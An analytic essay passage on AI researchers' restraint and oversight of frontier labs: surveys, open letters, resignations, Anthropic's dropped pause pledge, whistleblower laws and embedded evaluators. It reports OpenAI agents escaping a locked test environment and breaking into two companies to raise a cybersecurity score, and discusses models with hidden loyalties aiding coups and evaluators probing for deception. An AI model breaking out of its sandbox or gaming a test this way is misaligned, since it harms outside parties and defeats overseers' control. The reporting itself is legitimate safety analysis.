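Amodei thinks the best objection concerns motive rather than skill. Someone who wants to kill may dislike a weapon that could infect him and can't be aimed at particular victims, or may lack the patience for months of work even with AI help. Righetti's estimates support the point about patience. He guesses that only about 8 percent of the people willing to spend a month on such an attempt would continue for a year. An AI system would therefore have to speed up the work a great deal to help the typical novice. Amodei calls these deterrents "very flimsy protection", because motives can change and one patient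 attacker would be enough. He still bets that an attack won't happen as soon as it becomes widely possible.

Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about skilled attackers than about novices. AI can help an embittered virologist work faster and solve problems outside his speciality, and he already knows enough to notice when its advice is wrong. Amodei also accepts that AI may let experts cause more destruction than they could before. If so, the few experts who want to kill become more dangerous, even if he is right about the rest.

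## How AI researchers have acted on their concerns

A few companies develop the AI models that might one day help a novice make a virus, and many of the people who build these models think AI could cause a catastrophe. They work in organised projects, with salaries, colleagues and rivals, so how they act on that belief is relevant to both the disposition premise and the persistence premise.

### What researchers believe

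Surveys give different impressions of how worried AI researchers are, mainly because they ask very different questions. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* summarises a large survey that asked researchers to name, in their own words, what worried them most about AI. Only 3 percent of researchers, in both universities and industry, named a threat to human existence. A larger group worried about controlling advanced future systems. Most saw AI as a normal technology and were concerned about who uses it and how.

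In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked respondents for a probability instead. Half put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5 percent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Both results could be accurate, since someone who sees a 5 percent chance of disaster decades from now may still worry more about misinformation this year.

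Neither sample reliably represents the field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a response rate of 15 percent for its own survey, which had 2,778 respondents, and 4 percent for the other, which had about 50 percent more. AI Impacts is comparing a rival's work with its own, but 4 percent is very low. The people who decline may also differ from those who reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited in 2023. He declined because he thought many of the questions took the viewpoint of people who expect AI to end in disaster. If other sceptics did the same, the survey overstates how worried researchers are.

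For a much smaller survey about responsibility, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with experience or publications in machine learning, and about a tenth replied. According to Intelligibberish's blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), 78 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

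C. P. Snow thought that experts have a special responsibility because they see dangers before other people do. Field's result suggests that someone can be good at building AI systems without knowing one of the best-known arguments that such systems are dangerous. His sample was tiny, but it included specialists in AI safety, so the share of all AI researchers who know the argument may be even lower.

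Most respondents to these surveys probably don't build frontier models, and expressing concern on a questionnaire requires no sacrifice. The actions of people at the leading companies are better evidence.

### Protests and open letters

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) recounts that in the summer of 2018, over 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse images for the US Defense Department. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to design AI for weapons, but it withdrew that promise in 2025.

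In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees urged the two companies to resist similar pressure. Both companies were reportedly in talks to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

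Anthropic's refusal is one of the clearest examples of restraint by an AI company, because the company gave up business and accepted a penalty to limit what its technology could do to people. But one refusal may achieve little when competitors can take the contract. In their letter, the employees appealed to their own employers but did not promise to leave if the companies ignored them.

A larger letter, "Pacing the Frontier", concerned the development of AI itself. It appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into two outside companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. Altman is a leading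 advocate of fast AI development, so the pause suggests that an accident can produce restraint even when warnings have not done so.

Employees of AI companies signed a request for the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signers on the first day, all at companies building frontier models. Willison (2026) puts the total at 1,324 by 2 August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders.

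The share of the workforce that signed is hard to estimate. Google and Meta alone employ more than 200,000 people, so the signers were under 1 percent of all staff, but most of those employees do not work on frontier models. If 10,000 people at these companies worked on such models, the signers would be about 13 percent of them, and if 20,000 did, about 7 percent. On either assumption most did not sign, though some may not have seen the letter and others may have wanted something stronger.

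Signing also took little courage, since an employee who publicly agrees with his own chief executive is not dissenting. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi quotes OpenAI's statement that the world may at some point need to pace AI development.

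Unlike the physicists who boycotted missile defence money, the signers made no commitments about their own work and continued it. But their request was sensible if they believed no company could safely slow down alone. In earlier cases, restraint worked best when an authority could enforce it on everyone, and the signers were asking for the means of enforcement.

### People who left

Researchers have often left AI companies, but most of those who left kept building AI. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. In 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's safety work, resigned and said that safety there had "taken a back seat to shiny products". He and another senior researcher, John Schulman, joined Anthropic, while Sutskever founded a new company. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within months.

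These departures may have been acts of conscience, but whereas Joseph Rotblat stopped working on the bomb, Leike and Schulman took their skills to Anthropic, a competitor they presumably thought more responsible. If they were right, the move may have done some good. It also reduced the number of critics at OpenAI, as self-selection did at the Livermore weapons laboratory.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 is closer to Rotblat's. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused the industry of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and putting everyone's lives at risk (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). He thought the two companies were too focused on beating each other (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*,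 2026), and he called on other staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026).

Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Ten weeks later the company went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so he may have given up a great deal of money. His departure is strong evidence that he meant what he said, because he accepted a financial loss and explained himself when he left rather than decades later.

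Coxon also had the advantage of being able to explain himself publicly, whereas Rotblat had to keep his reasons secret. Coxon's announcement had over 115 million views within a day or so, partly because such resignations are unusual. His sacrifice shows that scruples can survive inside an AI company, but a single case is very little evidence of how often they do.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Employees who stay and raise concerns can also lose their jobs, although in the best-known case the two sides dispute the reason. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The newspaper later named them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had dismissed them for "violating our policies on accessing and handling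 sensitive company information", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

The three fired researchers replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July break-ins. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI dismissed them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

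OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say what information the researchers had mishandled.

Without that detail, outsiders can't tell who is right. An AI company has legitimate secrets, including some that would help attackers, and any employer might dismiss people who broke clear rules about them. Both sides could also be describing the events honestly, if the researchers thought their dealings with outsiders were part of the job and managers thought those dealings went beyond it.

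The dismissals affect the researchers' colleagues in the same way whichever side is right. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who hears that three safety researchers lost their jobs in a dispute over contact with outsiders, but not what they did wrong, can't know which conversations are safe, so the cautious choice is to have fewer of them. The staff of an AI company, like the bomb scientists at Chicago and Los Alamos, depend on their managers to allow discussion.

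### The argument that others will build it anyway

Some researchers who believe that AI could be catastrophic build it anyway. Their main defence is that others would build it without them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while the more careful ones would no longer be in a position to study how to make AI safe. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

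Spelled out, the argument has four premises.

1. Others will soon build powerful AI, whatever any one careful group does.
2. The outcome will be better if careful people are among the leaders, since they can do safety research, set an example and advise governments.
3. The careful group will stay careful while it competes.
4. Its participation will not speed up the race enough to cancel the benefit.

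According to this argument, if careful researchers refused to build these models, somebody else would build equally capable but less safe ones. This is possible because a replacement could have the same technical mastery and fewer scruples. The argument therefore relies on the persistence premise even more heavily than the argument from character does, because careful people achieve nothing by being at the frontier of the field if they become like everyone else once they compete.

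The claim that others will go ahead can be wrong, as it was for the Allied scientists who feared a German bomb. It can also be true only because everyone believes it. Suppose three companies would each prefer to stop but keep going because of the other two. Each can truthfully say that its rivals would continue without it, yet the race would end if all three could agree to stop and check that the others had. The agreement would fail if one of them, or a fourth company close behind, saw a rival's pause as an opportunity.

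Whether joining the AI race makes catastrophe more or less likely depends on probabilities that nobody knows. In an invented example, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careless company leads and 10 percent if a careful one does. If the careful company joins and has a 40 percent chance of leading, the overall risk falls from 20 to 16 percent. But if its entry makes everyone hurry, and this raises both risks by a third, the overall risk is about 21 percent, which is higher than if it had stayed out. In this example, joining reduces the overall risk only if the added hurry raises both risks by less than a quarter.

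The people who make such estimates usually have a stake in the answer. Holden Karnofsky, who promoted safety policies for AI companies and later led the revision of Anthropic's, opened his essay *We're Not Ready* (2023) by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He went on to warn that AI able to transform the world could arrive soon and that society was unprepared for it. His disclosure was honest, but it does not remove the bias that such interests can create.

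Critics regard the argument as a rationalisation. Chiodo (2026), in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, a course for Cambridge students, lists "If you don't do it, someone else will" among the ways employers press people to act against their own judgement. Chiodo says instead that someone else might or might not do it. The argument is convenient for anyone who already wants to do the work out of curiosity or for their career, which were among the reasons Rotblat gave for his colleagues' decision to stay.

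A convenient argument can still be sound. One way to tell a reason from an excuse is to ask what the person would do if the reason no longer applied. Rotblat, for example, left the Manhattan Project when he learned there was no German bomb. Researchers who build AI only because others will should be willing to say in advance what would make them stop, and work hard for rules that bind their competitors as well as themselves.

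### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that defined levels of AI capability and the protections each would require. For more than two years, the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

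On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Its new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models.

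Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests had not produced clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. Second, the company said that American politics had turned against regulation. Third, some of the protections it might need later were probably impossible without help from governments or other companies. For example, experts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, consider security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

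Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy, which was meant to make Anthropic careful. Announcing that a model had reached a dangerous level could have forced the company to stop, so it had an incentive not to disclose the danger.

The two analysts were at first rather negative about the change, especially the loss of the pause commitment. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. An actual pause would also have been a convincing signal that the danger was serious, because it would have been so expensive. They were less worried about losing the commitment than some other critics were, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. After studying the policy more closely, they came to view it more favourably, mainly because they think the risk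 reports and the list of safety goals make the company more transparent. They also prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep.

Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on what it had promised. Its policy had an escape clause from the beginning, at first only for an extreme emergency. The second version let the company lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund nevertheless say that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

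The timing supports both sides. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, pausing while less careful rivals raced ahead, "has not yet arisen". Revising the policy early was more honest than waiting until the promise was about to put the company at a disadvantage. But the company also withdrew its most demanding commitment before anyone could see whether it would keep it.

Anthropic kept its protections against biological and chemical weapons, which it says it built at reasonable cost and partly because the old policy required them. The policy therefore did change the company's conduct where restraint was reasonably easy. But Anthropic gave up the commitment that might have made it lose its place among the leading companies. That is weak evidence about anyone's sincerity but strong evidence against the persistence premise, because a company whose leaders say they fear AI has concluded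 that it can't promise restraint that would set it back while others compete.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It says the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees even though it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". The statement concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

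The signers were unusually varied. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists AI safety researchers, critics of AI on ethical grounds, people who want to build AI as fast as possible, a Nobel laureate in economics, and three winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Dietterich signed even though he had refused to answer a survey that he thought assumed a disaster, since people could object to how a company used its warnings without sharing its fears.

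Anthropic does warn about a danger while racing towards it, as critics charge, and its own policy explains why it thinks it has to. The critics' strongest point concerns the company's share sale, which raised more than $81 billion. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. A company that joined the race reluctantly, because others would run it anyway, would have less reason to advertise how well it is doing.

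Anthropic announced its February decision and explained it at length, so the word "quietly" is unfair. The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. This allegation matters more to the argument that a company should build AI because others will, since a developer that sincerely blames competition for its choices should want strict rules for everyone. Williams and Freund, who are more sympathetic to the company, also think it has done less to promote strong regulation than its own reasoning requires.

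The statement's organisers singled out Anthropic because it claims to be safer than its competitors. It may still be, and the statement doesn't show that it is less careful than they are. Some signers also had interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, and now runs another AI company. Most of the well-known signers were outsiders who gave up nothing by signing, so the statement is evidence of what people think of one group of frontier builders, not of restraint among those builders.

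Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Even a careful company can go wrong this way if it believes its lead is what makes the world safe, because it can then justify almost any compromise that keeps it ahead.

### Whether the most skilled researchers act differently

No data show that the ablest AI researchers hold back more or less often than their colleagues. There are famous researchers on every side. Pachocki and Sutskever signed the July letter, but so did many people who are little known outside their companies, and the signers' eminence tells us little unless we also know who chose not to sign.

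The signers gave their names, so a researcher could compare them with colleagues at the same company who did similar work and check whether those with more influential publications were more likely to sign. The result would still be hard to interpret, because a chief scientist who signs a letter that his company supports risks less than a new employee who signs one that it opposes.

The most skilled researchers have unusual freedom to refuse work. In June 2026 John Jumper, who had won a Nobel Prize for work at Google DeepMind, announced he was leaving for Anthropic. Noam Shazeer, another leading researcher, had just left Google despite a deal reportedly worth billions, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Companies compete so hard for such researchers that they would probably accept conditions the researchers set on their work.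 Nothing suggests that either man left because of safety concerns, and people with this much bargaining power have mostly used it to choose where to build AI.

### Where the comparison with weapons fails

A poison gas has one main purpose, but AI has large civilian benefits. Google DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs, for example, has AI-designed drug candidates entering clinical trials. An AI researcher who resigns might delay a medicine, a risk that chemists who refused to work on mustard gas did not face. A researcher who stays after weighing this is not necessarily callous, and not every decision to keep working is a failure of restraint. But AI researchers also have an excuse that Fritz Haber's staff did not, because almost any dangerous AI project might do some good.

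AI researchers can also change employers far more easily than Soviet weapons scientists could, often for better pay. This weakens the excuse that they had no choice. It also makes their departures harder to interpret, since a researcher who leaves one company for another may want better safety practices, a larger salary or more computers. Coxon's resignation is easier to interpret because he gave up money.

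The biggest difference is that nobody at Ypres doubted that chlorine killed people, whereas AI researchers still disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely, remote or a distraction from problems that AI already causes. Restraint requires believing in the harm, so continuing to work on AI is not evidence about the restraint of researchers who think the danger is negligible. The argument from character has to be tested on people who think AI could be catastrophic and have a job building it.

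## What AI labs can rely on besides character

Most AI researchers who fear a catastrophe have kept working, so a company or government that wants restraint needs methods that work when individual scruples fail. Nuclear forces, pathogen laboratories and chemists have tried several, none designed for AI.

### Screening staff

The US armed forces run a Personnel Reliability Program for people who guard, maintain or could launch nuclear weapons. Before granting access, officials review a background investigation and medical records and interview the candidate. Afterwards, supervisors and colleagues must report warning signs such as heavy drinking, debt or a family crisis, and members must report their own. An official can suspend anyone's access immediately. Under a separate rule, no one may be alone with a weapon. Herbert Abrams, a physician who studied the programme, found that it removed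 about 2.5 to 5 percent of its members each year from 1975 to 1990.

American biology has a lighter version of the nuclear programme's screening. The FBI checks everyone who works with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, mainly for criminal convictions and similar legal disqualifications. Since rules issued in 2012, laboratories that hold the worst of these, including anthrax and Ebola, must also judge whether each person is suitable and keep watching for changes. In 2009 the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended against requiring something closer to the nuclear programme, because there was little evidence that it would catch dangerous insiders and it would have burdened research.

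A hypothetical example illustrates the board's doubts. Suppose ten of a laboratory's 10,000 staff would misuse their access, and a screening test catches eight of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. The test will flag about 508 people, 500 of them harmless, and miss two of the ten who would misuse their access. A programme that takes away people's jobs for admitting to depression also gives them a reason to avoid treatment. The case of Bruce Ivins suggests that warning signs can also exist without reaching the people who decide on access.

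These programmes also screen for reliability rather than ethical restraint. In the military sense, a reliable person is stable, hard to blackmail and willing to carry out a lawful order. Fritz Haber would probably have passed such screening. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

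Screening therefore helps AI companies mainly against lone attackers such as spies, thieves and saboteurs. It can't provide the scruples that the disposition premise depends on. A company that wanted scrupulous people could ask an applicant's former colleagues whether he had ever reported bad news even when doing so hurt him, and could promote employees who do this. Nobody knows how well this would work, and a company racing its competitors might not want many such people.

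### Protecting people who object

Refusals stop a project only if nearly everyone refuses, but one person may be enough to expose it. Suppose each of 100 people on a project has only a 2 percent chance of reporting a serious danger. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 87 percent. The same arithmetic made it very likely that one of many groups would build a dangerous technology, but here it helps society. The people on a project would not decide independently, though. If they all see a colleague punished for speaking, they may all keep quiet, so it is very important to protect the first person who speaks.

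California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for disclosing that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their directors every quarter.

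SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices something alarming while training a model has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not of dangerous conduct that is legal. SB 53 also protects disclosures only to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It therefore doesn't protect disclosures to METR, the nonprofit at the centre of the OpenAI dismissals.

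European Union law protects more people. A 2019 directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Companies with 50 or more workers need an internal reporting channel. If an employer punishes someone who made a report, it has to prove that it acted for another reason. The directive also protects people who go to the press if the authorities failed to act or the public faces an imminent danger. The European Commission's AI Office accepts anonymous reports directly. But the directive protects reports of broken rules, so it too does little for someone worried about a danger that breaks no rules. A European court would also struggle to get a researcher in San Francisco her job back.

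Both laws protect employees against companies. Governments usually exempt their own classified work, so these laws would have done little for Joseph Rotblat, who had to keep his reasons for leaving Los Alamos secret, or for anyone at Biopreparat. If AI development moves into secret state projects, much of this protection will disappear.

Professional codes are weaker still. In 2015 chemists from more than twenty countries drew up the Hague Ethical Guidelines with the support of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the treaty banning those weapons. Under the guidelines, chemists should use their science to benefit humanity, guard against its misuse, and take responsibility for the actions of the people they supervise. Most chemists aren't licensed, so they can't lose a licence for ignoring the guidelines.

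There is some evidence that codes of ethics alone hardly affect decisions. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Showing some of them the Association for Computing Machinery's code made no detectable difference to their answers. A code may still help someone who has already decided to object, because she can point to a standard her profession has accepted, not just to her own conscience. The chemists' code also has a treaty behind it, with inspectors who can visit factories, but AI researchers have nothing comparable.

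### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

To make up for a weak effect premise, a rule has to bind everyone who could do the work. In November 2026 Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined American legislation for frontier labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the labs, and it would let the government block a risky training run. A lab with a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

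Anthropic said it abandoned its promise to pause because a careful company that stops alone only hands the lead to others. The proposals address that problem, since none of the leading companies loses its place if they all have to wait. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September.

According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself. The charge is plausible. Companies as rich as Anthropic can afford audits that a new competitor might not, and a waiting period that applies to everyone keeps the leading company ahead.

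But the benefit to Anthropic doesn't settle the matter, because any rule meant to let careful companies slow down safely will benefit them. A rule limited to frontier labs also wouldn't burden small companies, and an audit costs far less than training a frontier model. The more important questions are who would write the tests and whether officials could stop Anthropic when it wanted to continue. If the companies chose their own evaluators and defined what counts as a "much stronger" model, Sacks would have a good point.

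An American law would also not cover builders in other countries. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and expanded its programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Some members have used chemical weapons since joining. Even so, inspection has achieved far more than the chemists' consciences did in the First World War.

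### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Two AI companies have given outside evaluators access although no law required it. Until recently, evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind OpenAI's July break-ins because it arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it, and the risk depends partly on how well the company monitors the model.

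In September 2026 Amodei promised evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team this access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), published on the French technology site Clubic, reports that they can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

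Altman had made a similar promise. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their own training or controls, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

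The terms differ most in what the companies can keep out of print.

| Evaluation | What the company can withhold | What the evaluator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment risks | Anything, including the whole review | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| METR's November study of research speed at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Disclose that redactions occurred and whether findings depended on them |
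| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Certain sensitive findings | Publish without a veto |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Disclose whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and give the full version to a board committee |

The first row shows that formal rights alone do not determine how much a company restricts reviewers. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic could have blocked the review altogether but asked only for minor changes. The study of research speed had better formal terms, but the company removed most of the best evidence.

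Critics say OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, points out that the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages and only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

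The approved list is a serious weakness, because someone who wants to report a problem discreetly is unlikely to use a process that begins by notifying her employer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more favorable in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He thinks OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but agrees that it has not kept Altman's promise.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

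METR's work at Anthropic offers a rare chance to compare what the company's insiders believed with what the company published. Anthropic's regular risk reports cover the danger that AI will speed up the development of more powerful AI, and its policy sets a warning threshold for this. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause.

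In August 2026 the public version of the report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

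So the public report understated the acceleration, though it contained no plain falsehood. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold.

METR also made its own estimate, described in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Between August and October, a small team spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Most of this work came before the embedded team's access began. The researchers concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was roughly double its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI.

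The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Its analysis of benchmark scores gives 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one treats task difficulty, and 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. Well-specified tasks may also be a poor guide to the rest of the work. Even so, on 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, though it said it was relying on what it expected of future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

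In a similar earlier case, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report in May. In the report, Anthropic argued partly from a staff survey that there was very little risk of its models automating research. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, but found the survey too small and too crude to establish it. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

In both cases the errors made the situation look safer than the evidence justified. Two cases are a small sample, and self-interest doesn't obviously explain the errors, because a company about to sell shares also had a reason to advertise how fast it was moving. The errors could also have happened without anyone lying. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's staff understood the uncertainty and described it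 accurately in the private version, but the public learned of it only because outsiders could read both versions.

Even capable and honest insiders have to decide what to emphasise, which doubts to leave out and whether to place a figure above or below a threshold. They can sincerely make all of these choices in the company's favour, which is a reason not to rely on their judgement.

Outside scrutiny was incomplete too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate concern for anyone who fears a race, but Merton attributed scientists' honesty to peers who can check their results, and no other researcher can check these. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much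 more than would be ideal".

### When a project needs fewer people

AI could also make refusal less effective. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers to enforce their orders and officials to run the country. Coups have failed because these people refused. If AI systems can do the same work, a small group could seize power without them. The danger is greatest if the systems obey a few leaders, have secret loyalties trained into them, or have powerful abilities that only a few people can use.

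The same reasoning applies to building AI. In the example of a state that needs a hundred specialists and has a thousand to choose from, the project goes ahead unless more than 90 percent of them refuse. If AI reduces the number needed to ten, more than 99 percent have to refuse. The chance that anyone speaks up also falls. If each person has a 2 percent chance of doing so, it drops from 87 percent with a hundred people to 18 percent with ten.

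AI companies have not reached this point. METR found that in late 2026 AI was mainly helping people do research, with early signs of more independent work in some parts of training. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the largest cause of the speed-up. But in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the project, roughly estimates a similar figure, about ten, from the overall pace of progress. If these figures are even roughly right, a company that lost most of its researchers over a matter of conscience could still work as fast as it did a few years ago, although it would fall behind competitors that had kept their researchers.

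For a while, automation could instead make one person's refusal matter more. If AI does the routine work, the few people who still make the important decisions become harder to replace. But the company's leaders would choose those few, and would probably choose people who agree with them.

Davidson and his colleagues therefore want some of the restraint built into AI systems and the rules around them. Developers would train the systems not to help with coups, outsiders would audit them for hidden loyalties, and no single person would control the most powerful ones. These measures also depend on the people who carry them out, since developers who can train a system to refuse to help with a coup can also train it to comply.

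### Who checks the evaluators

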